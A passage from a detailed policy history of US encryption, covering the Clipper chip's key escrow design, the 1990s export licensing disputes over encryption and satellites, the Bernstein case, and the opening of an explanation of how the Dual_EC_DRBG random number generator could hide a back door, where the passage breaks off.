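Clipper used Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for the older DES. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so searching all the Skipjack keys would take 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as long. Five outside cryptographers whom the government invited to examine Skipjack assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. On that assumption, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what trying every DES key cost at the time.

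Every chip contained a serial number, a device key of its own, and a "family key" that all the chips shared. The device key *K* was made up of two random 80-bit numbers, *K*₁ and *K*₂:

*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. A person who has only *K*₁ learns nothing about the device key *K*, because every possible key remains equally likely. NIST held one component and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division held the other.

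At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh session key to encrypt the conversation. Each chip also sent a data field for investigators. It contained the session key, encrypted with the device key, along with the serial number and a short checksum, and the chip encrypted the whole field with the family key. Jo Ann Harris, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, described how investigators would use it in *Statement of Jo Ann Harris* (1994):

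1. Investigators obtain a court order for a wiretap, as they would for any other telephone.
2. If they hear only noise, they run the call through a special computer, which uses the family key to read the chip's serial number.
3. They send that number to both escrow agents and certify that they have a lawful wiretap and when it expires. A government lawyer must confirm this separately.
4. Each agent sends its component of the device key to the investigators' computer.
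5. The computer combines the components, recovers the session key and decrypts the call.
6. When the court's authorization ends, the computer must lose its ability to decrypt calls from that chip.

In the prototype, somebody had to carry out the last step by hand, as NIST (1994) told the Senate in written answers.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that the short checksum in the Clipper chip's law enforcement access field did not secure the escrow feature, as he recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). NIST (1994) replied that the chip still met its basic design objective.

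### From the NSA's design to a federal standard

According to NIST, the NSA proposed key escrow about five years before the 1994 hearings, in response to what law enforcement agencies said they needed. The agencies worked on it in a joint group that NIST and the NSA had set up under their 1989 memorandum. The FBI had not signed the memorandum but often attended the group's meetings. Companies and privacy groups had no part in the group, so people who would later have to buy or accept the chip had little influence on its design.

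McConnell understated the NSA's role when he described it as that of "technical advisors" to NIST and the FBI. The agency designed the cipher, the chips and the method of splitting the keys. AT&T's device probably sped up an existing project. Blaze remembers the NSA drawing up its plans in a hurry after it learned of the device, but the government had awarded the contract for the chip's logic design in late 1991, according to answers that John Podesta, the White House staff secretary, gave to industry and privacy groups in July 1993.

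Two presidents supported the work. In 1991, George H. W. Bush approved a plan to address wiretaps on digital telephone networks first and encryption about a year later, according to a memo reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bush Administration Memo on Digital Telephony*. In December 1992, after Bush had lost the election, an FBI official urged the bureau's director to make "one last effort" to get approval from Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser. The FBI memo, *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600* (1992), warned that the incoming Clinton administration might disavow the plan if it became public too early.

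Clinton instead adopted the chip within three months of taking office. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) describes the directive, under which the attorney general was to find organizations to hold the keys, buy devices for the government, and ask manufacturers to install the chip. The Commerce Department was to start writing a standard, which Clinton expected to be final within six months. The White House had not yet decided who would hold the keys, how freely companies could export the chip, or whether the government might restrict other encryption. It left the last two questions to a broader review that began at the same time, so it committed to Clipper before it finished studying the alternatives.

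In February 1993, a working group from the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department told the White House that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them. The group's paper, *Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), called for "legislation mandating the use of Government approved encryption products". By July, Podesta had ruled out new legislation to limit encryption. EPIC, which obtained the paper in 1995, said it appeared to conflict with the administration's promises that Clipper would stay voluntary. The paper shows what the agencies wanted, but not that the White House agreed. Some later accounts miss this distinction. The National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026), for example, calls the back door mandatory, although the 1993 directive only told the attorney general to ask manufacturers to install the chip.

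The agencies' missions explain much of the design. The NSA's two jobs explain why the cipher was strong and why nobody else could copy it, and the FBI's work explains why the design gave access to calls in real time. The design also survived a change of president and party, which suggests that it did not come from Clinton's preferences. The president's choice mattered more in deciding whether to make the chip compulsory. The security agencies had said compulsion was necessary, but the White House refused, and the resulting compromise was unlikely to work by the agencies' own reasoning.

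NIST's position fits the theory less well. Kammer defended Skipjack and said it made sense to draw on the world's foremost cryptographic agency, though a standards body that serves users might be expected to want a cipher everyone could inspect. Kammer was speaking for the administration, so his testimony is weak evidence of what NIST's staff wanted. As in 1989, NIST may also have gone along because the NSA had more expertise.

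NIST proposed the standard in July 1993 and received comments from 22 government organizations, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals. It did not publish exact totals for and against, but *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (NIST, 1994) reports that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, had collected and forwarded 225 of those 298 comments, so they are better evidence of organized opposition than of general public opinion. The government comments are harder to discount, though, and seven of the 22 government organizations were concerned that NIST had proposed the standard without announcing important details of the system, such as who would hold the keys.

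The comments led to technical corrections but did not change the basic design. The secretary of commerce approved the standard in February 1994 for voluntary use in unclassified telephone communications, including faxes and data sent by modem. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16million a year to run. Before adjusting for inflation, the annual figure was more than three times the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for all of NIST's new duties under the Computer Security Act.

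### The case for escrow and the replies

Harris told the Senate that evidence from electronic surveillance had helped convict more than 22,000 felons in a decade. Police used wiretaps sparingly, mostly against drug traffickers and organized crime, when other methods had failed or were too dangerous. Clipper would keep tapped calls intelligible without letting police tap anyone they could not already tap.

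Critics objected that no sensible criminal would buy a telephone to which the government held the keys. The NSA had a better answer than they usually allowed, arguing in *Written Questions for VADM McConnell* that criminals mostly want equipment that is easy to get and works with everyone else's. If ordinary telephones came with unbreakable encryption, every criminal would get excellent protection without trying. With escrowed encryption in those telephones, careful criminals would have to use something clumsier, and careless ones might be caught. The government was about to promote a much stronger cipher, and the NSA thought it irresponsible to do so in a form that would defeat lawful wiretaps.

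Escrow could also give people more privacy than they had. Most Americans used no encryption on their calls, so anyone with the right equipment could listen. Clipper would protect calls with a strong cipher, and the police would need the cooperation of two agencies outside law enforcement to listen in. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and one of the five reviewers of Skipjack, called the system technically sound in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation* (Denning, 1994).

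This argument depends on escrowed telephones becoming the norm. The FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had privately concluded that this would require a law, and the administration had promised not to seek one. Buyers could also encrypt a message with other software before sending it through Clipper. NIST and the NSA conceded that investigators would discover this only after decrypting the Clipper layer.

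Critics also objected to gathering so many keys in one system. The FBI had acknowledged in its briefing that a compromised list of keys could allow unauthorized access to calls. Splitting and encrypting the keys reduced the danger from a thief or one dishonest official, but did less to reassure people who distrusted the government as a whole, because both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch. By June 1994, officials were looking for alternative agents outside the cabinet departments.

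Later experience gives some support to the critics. Blaze notes that investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps officially counted for 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting evidence. He argues that they had adapted, often by obtaining the unencrypted text or the keys from a computer at one end. The figures probably understate the problem, since investigators may not seek a wiretap they expect to be useless. Even so, the figures are far from what officials had predicted in 1994.

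### What secrecy did to trust

The government had a coherent reason to keep Skipjack secret. If it had published the cipher, anyone could have built devices that used it without escrow, and criminals or foreign governments would have gained strong encryption that the United States could not read. The secrecy was also partly routine. Podesta explained that the NSA classified every algorithm it used for defense systems.

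Users could not check the system they were asked to trust. Fifteen industry organizations and 193 individuals, about 70 percent of the non-government commenters, objected to the secret algorithm, and some suspected a back door besides the official one. The NSA had foreseen the problem, since EPIC's list of released files includes an agency memo from January 1993 about appointing outside mathematicians to examine Clipper. The outside reviewers who eventually examined it found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. But the public had to take the word of five people the government had chosen, and their published findings covered the cipher, not the escrow mechanism in which Blaze found a weakness.

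Officials made matters worse by being vague about who had designed the chip. The White House announcement credited "government engineers" and did not name the NSA. The privacy activist John Gilmore, who obtained government files two months later, reported in *Some FOIA results re Clipper* (Gilmore, 1993) that officials had deliberately left the "national security community" out of their public statements. NIST had been similarly vague about who designed the signature standard in 1991. Keeping the algorithm secret at least served the escrow scheme, but hiding who designed it did nothing to protect wiretaps and gave critics a reason to doubt other assurances.

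On the day the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, EFF's chairman, Mitchell Kapor, praised the administration's process and mainly questioned the need for a secret standard (*Electronic Frontier Foundation responds to Clinton Administration Digital Privacy and Security proposals*, EFF, 1993). A year later, Senator Patrick Leahy (1994) cited a Time/CNN poll in which 80 percent of Americans opposed the program.

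### Why it failed

According to Blaze, AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on the system, and it did so with a promise of government orders. The FBI had planned to buy 9,000 of the devices for about $9 million. Other manufacturers had little reason to follow, because they could increasingly add encryption in software at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip from an approved supplier. Blaze thinks the expense of the chip and the danger of storing so many keys would have made the project fail even if the escrow mechanism had been stronger.

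Industry and civil-liberties groups campaigned together. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer at Sun Microsystems, testified in *Key Escrow* (Diffie, 1994) partly on behalf of the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group. This coalition had more than 50 members and had sent the White House 114 questions about Clipper. Stephen Walker (1994), the president of a computer security company, testified at the same hearing that limits on encryption exports were hurting American economic interests.

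The administration tried to make Clipper attractive by allowing its export to most countries while keeping tighter limits on other strong encryption. Foreign customers were still a particular difficulty because Washington could obtain the keys. That access made the chip acceptable to the NSA for export, but it was also the feature most likely to put foreign buyers off. NIST suggested that some foreign companies would not mind, such as a pay-television distributor that wanted only to stop people from watching without paying. It did not expect foreign governments to become a major market.

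In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore (1994) wrote to Maria Cantwell, a member of Congress who wanted looser export rules. In a passage reproduced by Elon University, Gore offered to work with industry on a cheaper, more versatile escrow system that could run in software and would not need a classified algorithm. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft said the administration had "blinked", according to a news story that Marshall Clow (1994) reposted to a mailing list. EFF called Clipper "a dead end". Leahy, however, saw no change in policy, because Clipper remained the federal standard for telephones and the administration still favored key escrow.

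Leahy was right about the formal position. Kammer had already told the Senate in May that officials were open to software alternatives and had made no decision about communication between computers. But Gore was now offering to give up the special hardware and the secret cipher, which the administration had defended as necessary a few months earlier. Pressure from companies and their allies in Congress explains this retreat better than the agencies' missions, which had not changed.

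Congress had also authorized $800,000 for a study of encryption policy by the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions. The NSA refused to delay Clipper until the study was ready, because it feared other encryption products would take over the market in the meantime. The council published its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, in May 1996, when Clipper was already defunct. The council recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States. It also advised the government to try escrow in its own systems but not to promote it aggressively to everyone else, because the method was unproven.

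Most members of the council's committee had security clearances and received classified briefings. The committee still concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that people could debate the policy reasonably without secret information. These conclusions make it doubtful that critics would have been more sympathetic if they had known what the NSA knew, as officials had often suggested. They also suggest that much of the dispute was about how to weigh privacy and commerce against surveillance.

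## Export licensing for encryption and satellites, 1992 to 2014

While promoting Clipper, the government also used export licences to keep strong encryption scarce. Buying a telephone with an escrow chip was voluntary, but a company needed permission to sell strong encryption abroad. The licences affected Americans too. Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A separate, stronger version for the home market would have cost money and shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior, so most companies sold everyone the weaker product. Diffie was hardly neutral, having testified against Clipper, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a survey for members of Congress, describes the same effect.

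Satellite makers had a similar quarrel with the licensing system, and Congress and the president moved responsibility for licensing satellites back and forth between two departments. Much depended on which department was in charge, which is relevant to AI oversight because the government would apply export controls to AI models in 2026.

### Two lists of controlled goods

American law divided controlled exports between two lists. The State Department ran the munitions list under the Arms Export Control Act, and the Commerce Department ran the dual-use list, for goods with both military and civilian uses, under the Export Administration Act. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the encryption study that Congress commissioned during the Clipper dispute, describes how the lists differed.

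| | Munitions list (State) | Dual-use list (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Why a product is on it | It is military in character, whatever the buyer wants it for | Its performance passes a stated level |
| Grounds for refusing a licence | General, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk that the goods will reach a forbidden country |
| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
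| Similar products from foreign companies | State may ignore them | Commerce must consider them |
| Government approval before export | Necessary | Generally unnecessary |
| Appeal to a judge | No | Yes |

The munitions list let officials give little weight to the cost of a needless restriction (*D* in the earlier worked example), while the dual-use list required them to count it.

The government usually reviewed a dual-use product once, after which the company could sell it widely, whereas a munitions licence normally covered one product and one named customer. Diffie and Landau note that approval could take weeks or months, often longer than a business would wait even for a major computer system. Many manufacturers also sold through dealers and did not know who the final customer was.

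Encryption had been on the munitions list since a time when armies and governments were almost its only users. By the 1990s banks and software companies needed it too, and civilian products were hard to distinguish from military ones. Governments can treat hunting rifles differently from artillery because the weapons differ, but a cipher good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough to protect a top-secret message.

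The choice of list therefore largely determined how freely a company could export. The State Department made that choice with technical advice from the NSA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the NSA also advised on individual licences, considering how sensitive the product was and who would use it.

The National Research Council's committee concluded from discussions with senior intelligence officials that they wanted to delay the spread of encryption and did not expect to stop it. Delay was valuable to an agency that intercepts communications because it meant a few more years of readable messages. Licensing also gave the government a detailed look at new products and some influence over their design, because any company that wanted to export had to explain how its product worked.

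### The 40-bit arrangement

In 1992 the government agreed to move some ordinary software to the dual-use list if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. Diffie and Landau describe this as a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, the company that owned the two approved ciphers. The National Research Council's chronology, which came from the NSA, instead names the Software Publishers Association, an industry group.

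To qualify, a company had to pass a test. The State Department sent it some data and a random key, the company encrypted the data with its product, and the department checked the result against the correct answer. The product also had to prevent users from altering the encryption. The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter rather than the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

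A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could have tried them all in about a month. The 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard would have taken the same computer 65,536 times as long, or nearly 5,500 years. Computers improved quickly, and in January 1997 an attack broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation used equipment that cost less than $250,000 to show that 56 bits were also too few.

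Even 40-bit encryption caused problems for the NSA. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select or discard each message. When few messages are encrypted, the encryption itself marks them as interesting, but when many are, even weakly, the equipment cannot sort them and its disks fill up. This helps explain why the agency resisted the widespread use of encryption that it could easily have broken one message at a time.

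The State Department generally let banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies have stronger encryption for their own use. Other buyers abroad had to accept 40-bit keys, find a foreign supplier or wait for a licence.

### The appeal ladder of Executive Order 12981

Commerce had the final say over licences for items on the dual-use list, but other agencies wanted a part in the decision. Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), usually known as Executive Order 12981, gave State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the right to review any application. The NSA had no such right of its own and had to work through the Defense Department.

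If every agency used all the time the order allowed, a disputed application would go through these steps:

1. By day 9, Commerce checks the application and sends it to the reviewing agencies.
2. By day 39, each agency recommends approval or refusal. An agency that wants a refusal must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation that support them. Silence counts as consent.
3. By day 53, if the agencies disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides. The secretary of commerce appoints the chair, who must consider the agencies' views but need not follow the majority.
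4. By day 58, an agency that objects can appeal, but an official whom the Senate has confirmed must sign the appeal.
5. By day 69, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, at the level of assistant secretaries, decides by majority vote.
6. By day 74, a dissenting agency can appeal again, this time with a letter from its head.
7. By day 85, the Export Administration Review Board, whose members are the heads of the agencies, decides by majority vote.
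8. By day 90, the head of a dissenting agency can write to the president.

The clock stopped for certain tasks, such as checking a foreign buyer or consulting allies, and the president had no deadline.

The design favoured Commerce in routine cases, because its appointee made the first decision alone and an agency that disliked it had to spend a senior official's time on an appeal. On appeal, Commerce had one vote out of five and could be outvoted, which gave the security agencies more influence over cases they cared about enough to pursue.

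The 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA had let the NSA hold up a project by declining to agree, whereas under Clinton's order an agency that did not act lost its say in the decision.

### Encryption moves to Commerce

In early 1996 the White House was not planning to move encryption to the dual-use list. In *Export Control Reform*, Stern (1996) forwarded to President Clinton a memo from national security adviser Anthony Lake and economic adviser Laura Tyson about moving commercial satellite licensing to the Commerce Department. Lake and Tyson assured Clinton that encryption would stay on the munitions list unless it was part of a civilian satellite, and called this "a key priority for NSA".

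Eight months later, Clinton moved commercial encryption to Commerce after all. In the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), he cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's importance to the American economy. He also said Commerce could control these exports without harming national security. The State Department kept control of products designed for military use.

Clinton, however, attached conditions that preserved much of the old system. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Executive Order 13026, 1996) set aside the rules that required Commerce to take foreign competition into account. The secretary of commerce could still consider whether foreign companies sold similar products, but did not have to approve an export because they did. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote at the appeal stages and full membership of the Operating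 Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* understates Justice's role by calling it advisory.

Under the accompanying memorandum, an export had to pass both a national security test and a foreign policy test, whatever the destination. Officials would treat source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as a product rather than information, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. If Congress passed a new export law that did not allow adequate controls, encryption could return to the munitions list.

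Diffie and Landau report that the staff who handled encryption licences moved from State to Commerce along with the work, which made people suspect that little else would change. The move is a useful test for theories of bureaucratic politics because the department changed while the rules, the reviewers and probably many of the habits stayed similar. If the department's mission had been decisive, a quick and broad relaxation should have followed. The actual relaxation was narrow and served the FBI and the NSA as well as exporters.

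Commerce's interim rule, published in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30, allowed companies to export 56-bit encryption for two years, after a single review, if they promised to develop key recovery. Key recovery was a new name for key escrow, in which a private company or the user's own organization could now hold the spare key. The government renewed each licence every six months, but only if the company was making progress. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. According to a White House paper quoted by the House Committee on National Security, the administration accepted a temporary risk to security to speed up the development of key recovery.

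Some companies built such products, but many others objected to letting export officials design their software. They could also point to foreign competitors, since a 1997 survey by Trusted Information Systems, a computer security company, found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. Network Associates, an American company, arranged for a Swiss firm to write a version of Pretty Good Privacy, a popular encryption program, from a published book, because the law let people export the book but not the software.

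In September 1998 the administration dropped the condition for 56-bit products. By then, many customers wanted 128-bit products. William Daley, the secretary of commerce, had already said that the policy was right but its implementation was a failure.

### Rival versions of the SAFE bill

Exporters also lobbied Congress. In February 1997 Representative Robert Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which would have given Commerce sole authority over civilian encryption exports and required it to approve most of them. Five House committees considered the bill and produced very different versions.

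The House Committee on Commerce's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997) kept the Commerce Department's exclusive authority, but the House Committee on National Security's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1997* (1997) removed it, by a vote of 45 to 1. The Intelligence Committee went further, according to Alan's *House Committee Approves Unprecedented Domestic Crypto Restrictions*, an alert from opponents of the controls.

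| House committee, 1997 | Main effect of its version |
|---|---|
| Judiciary; International Relations | Kept the looser export rules |
| Commerce | Let the secretary of commerce alone control civilian exports, and set up a centre in the Justice Department to help police with encrypted evidence |
| National Security | Required the secretary of defense to agree to Commerce's decisions, had the president set a maximum strength for easy export each year, and barred appeals to a judge |
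| Intelligence | Banned encryption products, even within the United States, that did not give police immediate access to the readable text |

Members of the committees that oversaw the armed forces and intelligence agencies generally wanted controls, while members of the committees that oversaw commerce wanted exports. Congress was therefore not neutral in the rivalry, since each side had allies there who could rewrite the bill.

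Expertise may also explain part of the split. Representative Patrick Kennedy, a member of the National Security Committee, wrote that a classified NSA briefing had convinced him the original bill would undo much of the committee's work on defense. The National Research Council's committee had recommended looser export controls after its own briefings, perhaps because it had to consider more than military strength.

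Some objections concerned computer exports rather than reading messages. The National Security Committee objected that the original bill would have required the government to approve a computer for export if it contained encryption software already on sale. A company could therefore have loaded such software onto a supercomputer and demanded permission to export it. Commerce Under Secretary William Reinsch confirmed this in testimony.

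Reinsch's position is the hardest to explain with a theory based on turf. The bill would have given his department exclusive authority, yet he told the committee that it went "far beyond what the administration can entertain". He did not want to share more authority with Defense either. Reuters reported that the administration had "serious problems" with the Defense secretary's veto, although it preferred the National Security Committee's approach to the earlier bill (story forwarded to a mailing list by Jonah, 1997). Reinsch was defending the arrangement that Clinton had chosen. Commerce had also opposed a bill in 1985 that would have strengthened one of its own agencies, so its leaders seem to have put loyalty to the administration before a larger role.

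The FBI was less obedient. In September 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate subcommittee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into products sold in the United States. Vice President Gore later said this was the FBI's view and that the administration's policy had not changed. The Intelligence Committee nevertheless took up Freeh's appeal and approved similar requirements. This appeal to Congress is close to what the theory predicts when an agency fails to get what it wants inside the executive branch.

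None of the versions became law. Goodlatte reintroduced the bill in 1999 with about 258 co-sponsors, well over half of the House's 435 members. Diffie and Landau write that SAFE passed all five committees that year, but the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees had again replaced its export provisions with strict ones. The co-sponsors alone were about 32 votes short of the two-thirds of a full House needed to override a presidential veto, but the support was large enough to make the administration worry about losing control of the issue.

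### The Bernstein litigation

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method he had developed. He sued the government, arguing that the First Amendment barred it from requiring a licence to publish. A federal district court in California agreed that source code was speech and ruled against the State Department's licensing rules. After the Commerce Department took over encryption licensing, Bernstein challenged the new rules and won again.

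In May 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority found that Commerce's system failed the test for systems that require permission before people can speak. Such a system must limit how long officials can take, provide quick court review, and make the government prove its case in court. The majority objected, among other things, that the process for resolving disputes between agencies had no firm deadline. Clinton's order had set time limits for every committee but none for the president, so an application that reached him could wait indefinitely.

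The dissenting judge thought the majority had misunderstood how most people use encryption software. They use it to protect their data, not to express ideas, and the government was controlling that use. The government also did not restrict printed articles and books. Opponents thought this was absurd, because anyone could type or scan the code from a book, but the exemption supported the government's claim that it was not trying to suppress ideas.

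Other courts were also divided. A court in Washington, DC, allowed the State Department to block the export of a computer disk containing code that the department let people export in a book. In Ohio, law professor Peter Junger lost at first, but in April 2000 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code and sent his case back to the lower court.

Bernstein's victory lost its force as precedent in September 1999, when the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then changed its rules, and the larger group never decided the case. In February 2000 Commerce told Bernstein that he could post his code. The litigation pressured the government but did not settle what the Constitution required, and the new rules spared officials the risk of a broader defeat in the Supreme Court.

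### The liberalization of 1999 and 2000

The administration announced the new policy on September 16, 1999. Companies could export encryption with keys of any length to businesses and individuals in all but seven countries, which the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. They could also sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments. For stronger products, a company would submit to one technical review before export and generally report its foreign sales.

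In 1997 William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told Congress that the SAFE encryption bill would do "irreparable harm" to national security. Two years later John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, needed to explain what had changed. He said of the new strategy, "We created the first draft," and rejected a news report that the president had sacrificed security to please the technology industry (*Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, White House, 1999).

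One of his reasons was that the Defense Department, the largest organization in cyberspace, needed good encryption for itself. Another was that the old rules, which varied by country, industry and key length, were so complicated that they led to mistakes. He added that Defense and the intelligence agencies would invest in new tools for working in a world with more encryption. He also argued that the new policy kept a meaningful technical review and information about where products went, both of which SAFE would have removed.

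Diffie and Landau suggest another reason for the shift. Officials had sought public support for controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and the proposals had come to serve police who wanted to read particular messages with a court's permission. Key recovery was less useful to intelligence agencies, which wanted to search large volumes of foreign communications without anyone's cooperation. The military also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure only if manufacturers could sell secure products to everyone.

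These explanations fit an agency that kept its mission but changed its view of how to pursue it. By 1999 the NSA's job of protecting communications gave Defense more reason to accept strong encryption. The policy also protected the agency's interception work by keeping tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over products for large communications networks, which were the main targets of American eavesdropping.

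Hamre denied that companies had forced the change, but there was clear outside pressure. CIOL, a technology news outlet, reported that observers thought Clinton and Gore were trying to stay ahead of events that would have ended the old rules anyway. It mentioned the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the bills in Congress, and lobbying that was complicating the Democrats' plans for the 2000 election. Diffie and Landau add the growth of the internet and of free software whose source code anyone could copy and change. Hamre's account and the one based on outside pressure can both be true, because an agency that expects to lose has good reason to write the first draft of the new policy.

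The Justice Department had to accept a greater loss. Attorney General Janet Reno acknowledged that more criminals and terrorists would use encryption under the new policy. In return, the administration proposed a bill that included $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help police deal with encryption, and legal rules for obtaining keys that people had chosen to leave with a third party. No member introduced the bill before that Congress ended. Commerce had defended the controls in 1997 and now welcomed their relaxation, following the administration's position both times.

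The final rules of January 2000 were looser than the September plan in several respects, because companies and privacy groups had criticized the first draft. Six months later, the Clinton administration further eased exports to 23 countries, after European governments had agreed to remove most controls on trade in encryption among themselves and with close partners. The American agencies bargaining over their country's rules could not stop foreign companies from selling encryption.

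### Satellites change departments three times

The satellite case is closer to an experiment, because responsibility for the same product moved from State to Commerce and back. Before 1996 the two departments shared it. A communications satellite was on the munitions list if it met any of nine criteria related to military or intelligence concerns, and on the dual-use list otherwise.

The March 1996 memo from Lake and Tyson shows how the first transfer came about. Agencies had disagreed for years over how many satellites, and how much jet engine technology, to move to Commerce. Representative Toby Roth, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for export law, had put his own answers in a bill, but he offered to remove them if the agencies reached an agreement themselves. Commerce, State and Defense then agreed on terms, and Clinton approved the transfer. The agencies preferred their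 own compromise to one written by Congress, so Roth influenced the outcome without passing his bill.

Defense obtained a change to the appeals process as part of the deal. For satellites and engine technology, the agencies would make the first decision by majority vote instead of leaving it to Commerce's chair. Clinton explained in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996) that the change was meant to ensure that officials took full account of national security and foreign policy.

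If Commerce and Energy wanted to approve a satellite export while State, Defense and the arms control agency objected, the result could depend on the procedure. Under the ordinary procedure, Commerce's chair could approve the export, and the objectors would have to appeal. Under the satellite procedure, the objectors would win the first vote three to two, and Commerce would have to appeal. The same opinions could therefore produce different results if nobody appealed.

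Stern expected some members of Congress to complain that the transfer put business before security, but thought that Defense's support would blunt the criticism. That support blunted it only briefly. Investigators began to examine whether American satellite companies, while looking into failed launches, had helped China improve its rockets. Rockets that carry satellites use much of the same technology as long-range missiles, so advice about the rockets could also help with missiles. Congress passed a law in 1998 that put commercial satellites back on the munitions list, and the State Department took over their licensing in March 1999. In 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to move them, and many commercial satellites returned to Commerce's list from 2014, although strict limits on exports to China remained.

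The second transfer took away many of the advantages exporters had gained from the first. Under Commerce's procedure, the agencies had to decide a case or send it to the president within 90 days, not counting periods when the clock stopped. Munitions licences had no comparable deadline in the system the National Research Council described. This difference would matter to a buyer planning a launch even if both departments eventually approved the licence.

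American satellite manufacturers lost world market share after 1999, and the industry blamed the munitions rules. The rules very likely cost it some sales, because foreign customers could avoid the delay and uncertainty by buying elsewhere. But European manufacturers were also becoming stronger competitors, and the collapse of the telecommunications boom after 2000 reduced demand for satellites. The fall in market share alone does not show how much each factor mattered. Better evidence would come from comparing orders that needed an American export licence with similar orders that did not, or from customers who had rejected an American bid because of the licence.

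The satellite case also cannot isolate the effect of changing departments, because the legal tests, the deadlines and the political climate changed in 1999 too. Officials in any department would probably have become more cautious after the China investigations, when approving the wrong export could have ended a career. It is safest to conclude that moving satellites to State made exports harder, but not that State's mission alone was responsible.

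For encryption exports, which department handled licensing mattered less than the rules it applied. Licensing moved to Commerce in 1996 with most restrictions in place, and exporters gained little at first. The large change came three years later, under the same president and the same department, after technology, foreign competition, a court ruling and a popular bill had made the old policy hard to sustain.

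Agency missions explain those conditions fairly well. Justice got a vote on encryption, Defense got majority voting on satellites, and the NSA kept its chance to examine new products and some control over sales to foreign governments. Missions explain the timing of the major changes less well. Congress prompted the 1996 satellite transfer, ordered its reversal in 1998 and made the partial return possible in 2013. In the encryption dispute, Congress passed no bill and no court issued a final ruling, but the prospect of either gave the administration a reason to act first.

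## The NSA's part in public encryption standards, 2000 to 2026

Once companies could export strong encryption freely, the quality of the published standards mattered more than the licensing rules. NIST wrote many of these standards for civilian federal agencies, but companies around the world adopted them too. The law required NIST to consult the NSA on the standards.

The NSA's help had often been valuable. In the 1970s the agency contributed to unexplained changes to the internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard, and some cryptographers suspected sabotage. Outsiders could not tell what the changes were for until years later, when outside researchers discovered a new method of attack and found that the changes protected against it. The NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which weakened the cipher. Two reviewers recall these episodes in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines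 Development Process* (2014), a report by the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which advises NIST.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a back door

Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random number generator. The generator starts from a secret number, called its state, and uses it to calculate outputs that look random, updating the state each time. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later outputs and any keys made from them, however strong the cipher is.

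NIST published a standard with four such generators in 2006. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfy a certain equation. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve. This multiplication is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, as with the calculation of the number *y* in the Digital Signature Standard.

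The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, set out the steps the generator repeats:

1. It multiplies *P* by the current state. The *x*-coordinate of the result is a number *r*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *r*, drops 16 bits of the *x*-coordinate and outputs the rest.
3. It multiplies *P* by *r*. The *x*-coordinate of this point is the next state.

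Now suppose an eavesdropper knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. The eavesdropper sees an output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. The correct guess reveals the point *rQ*, and multiplying it by *e* gives

*e* × (*rQ*) = *r* × (*eQ*) = *rP*.

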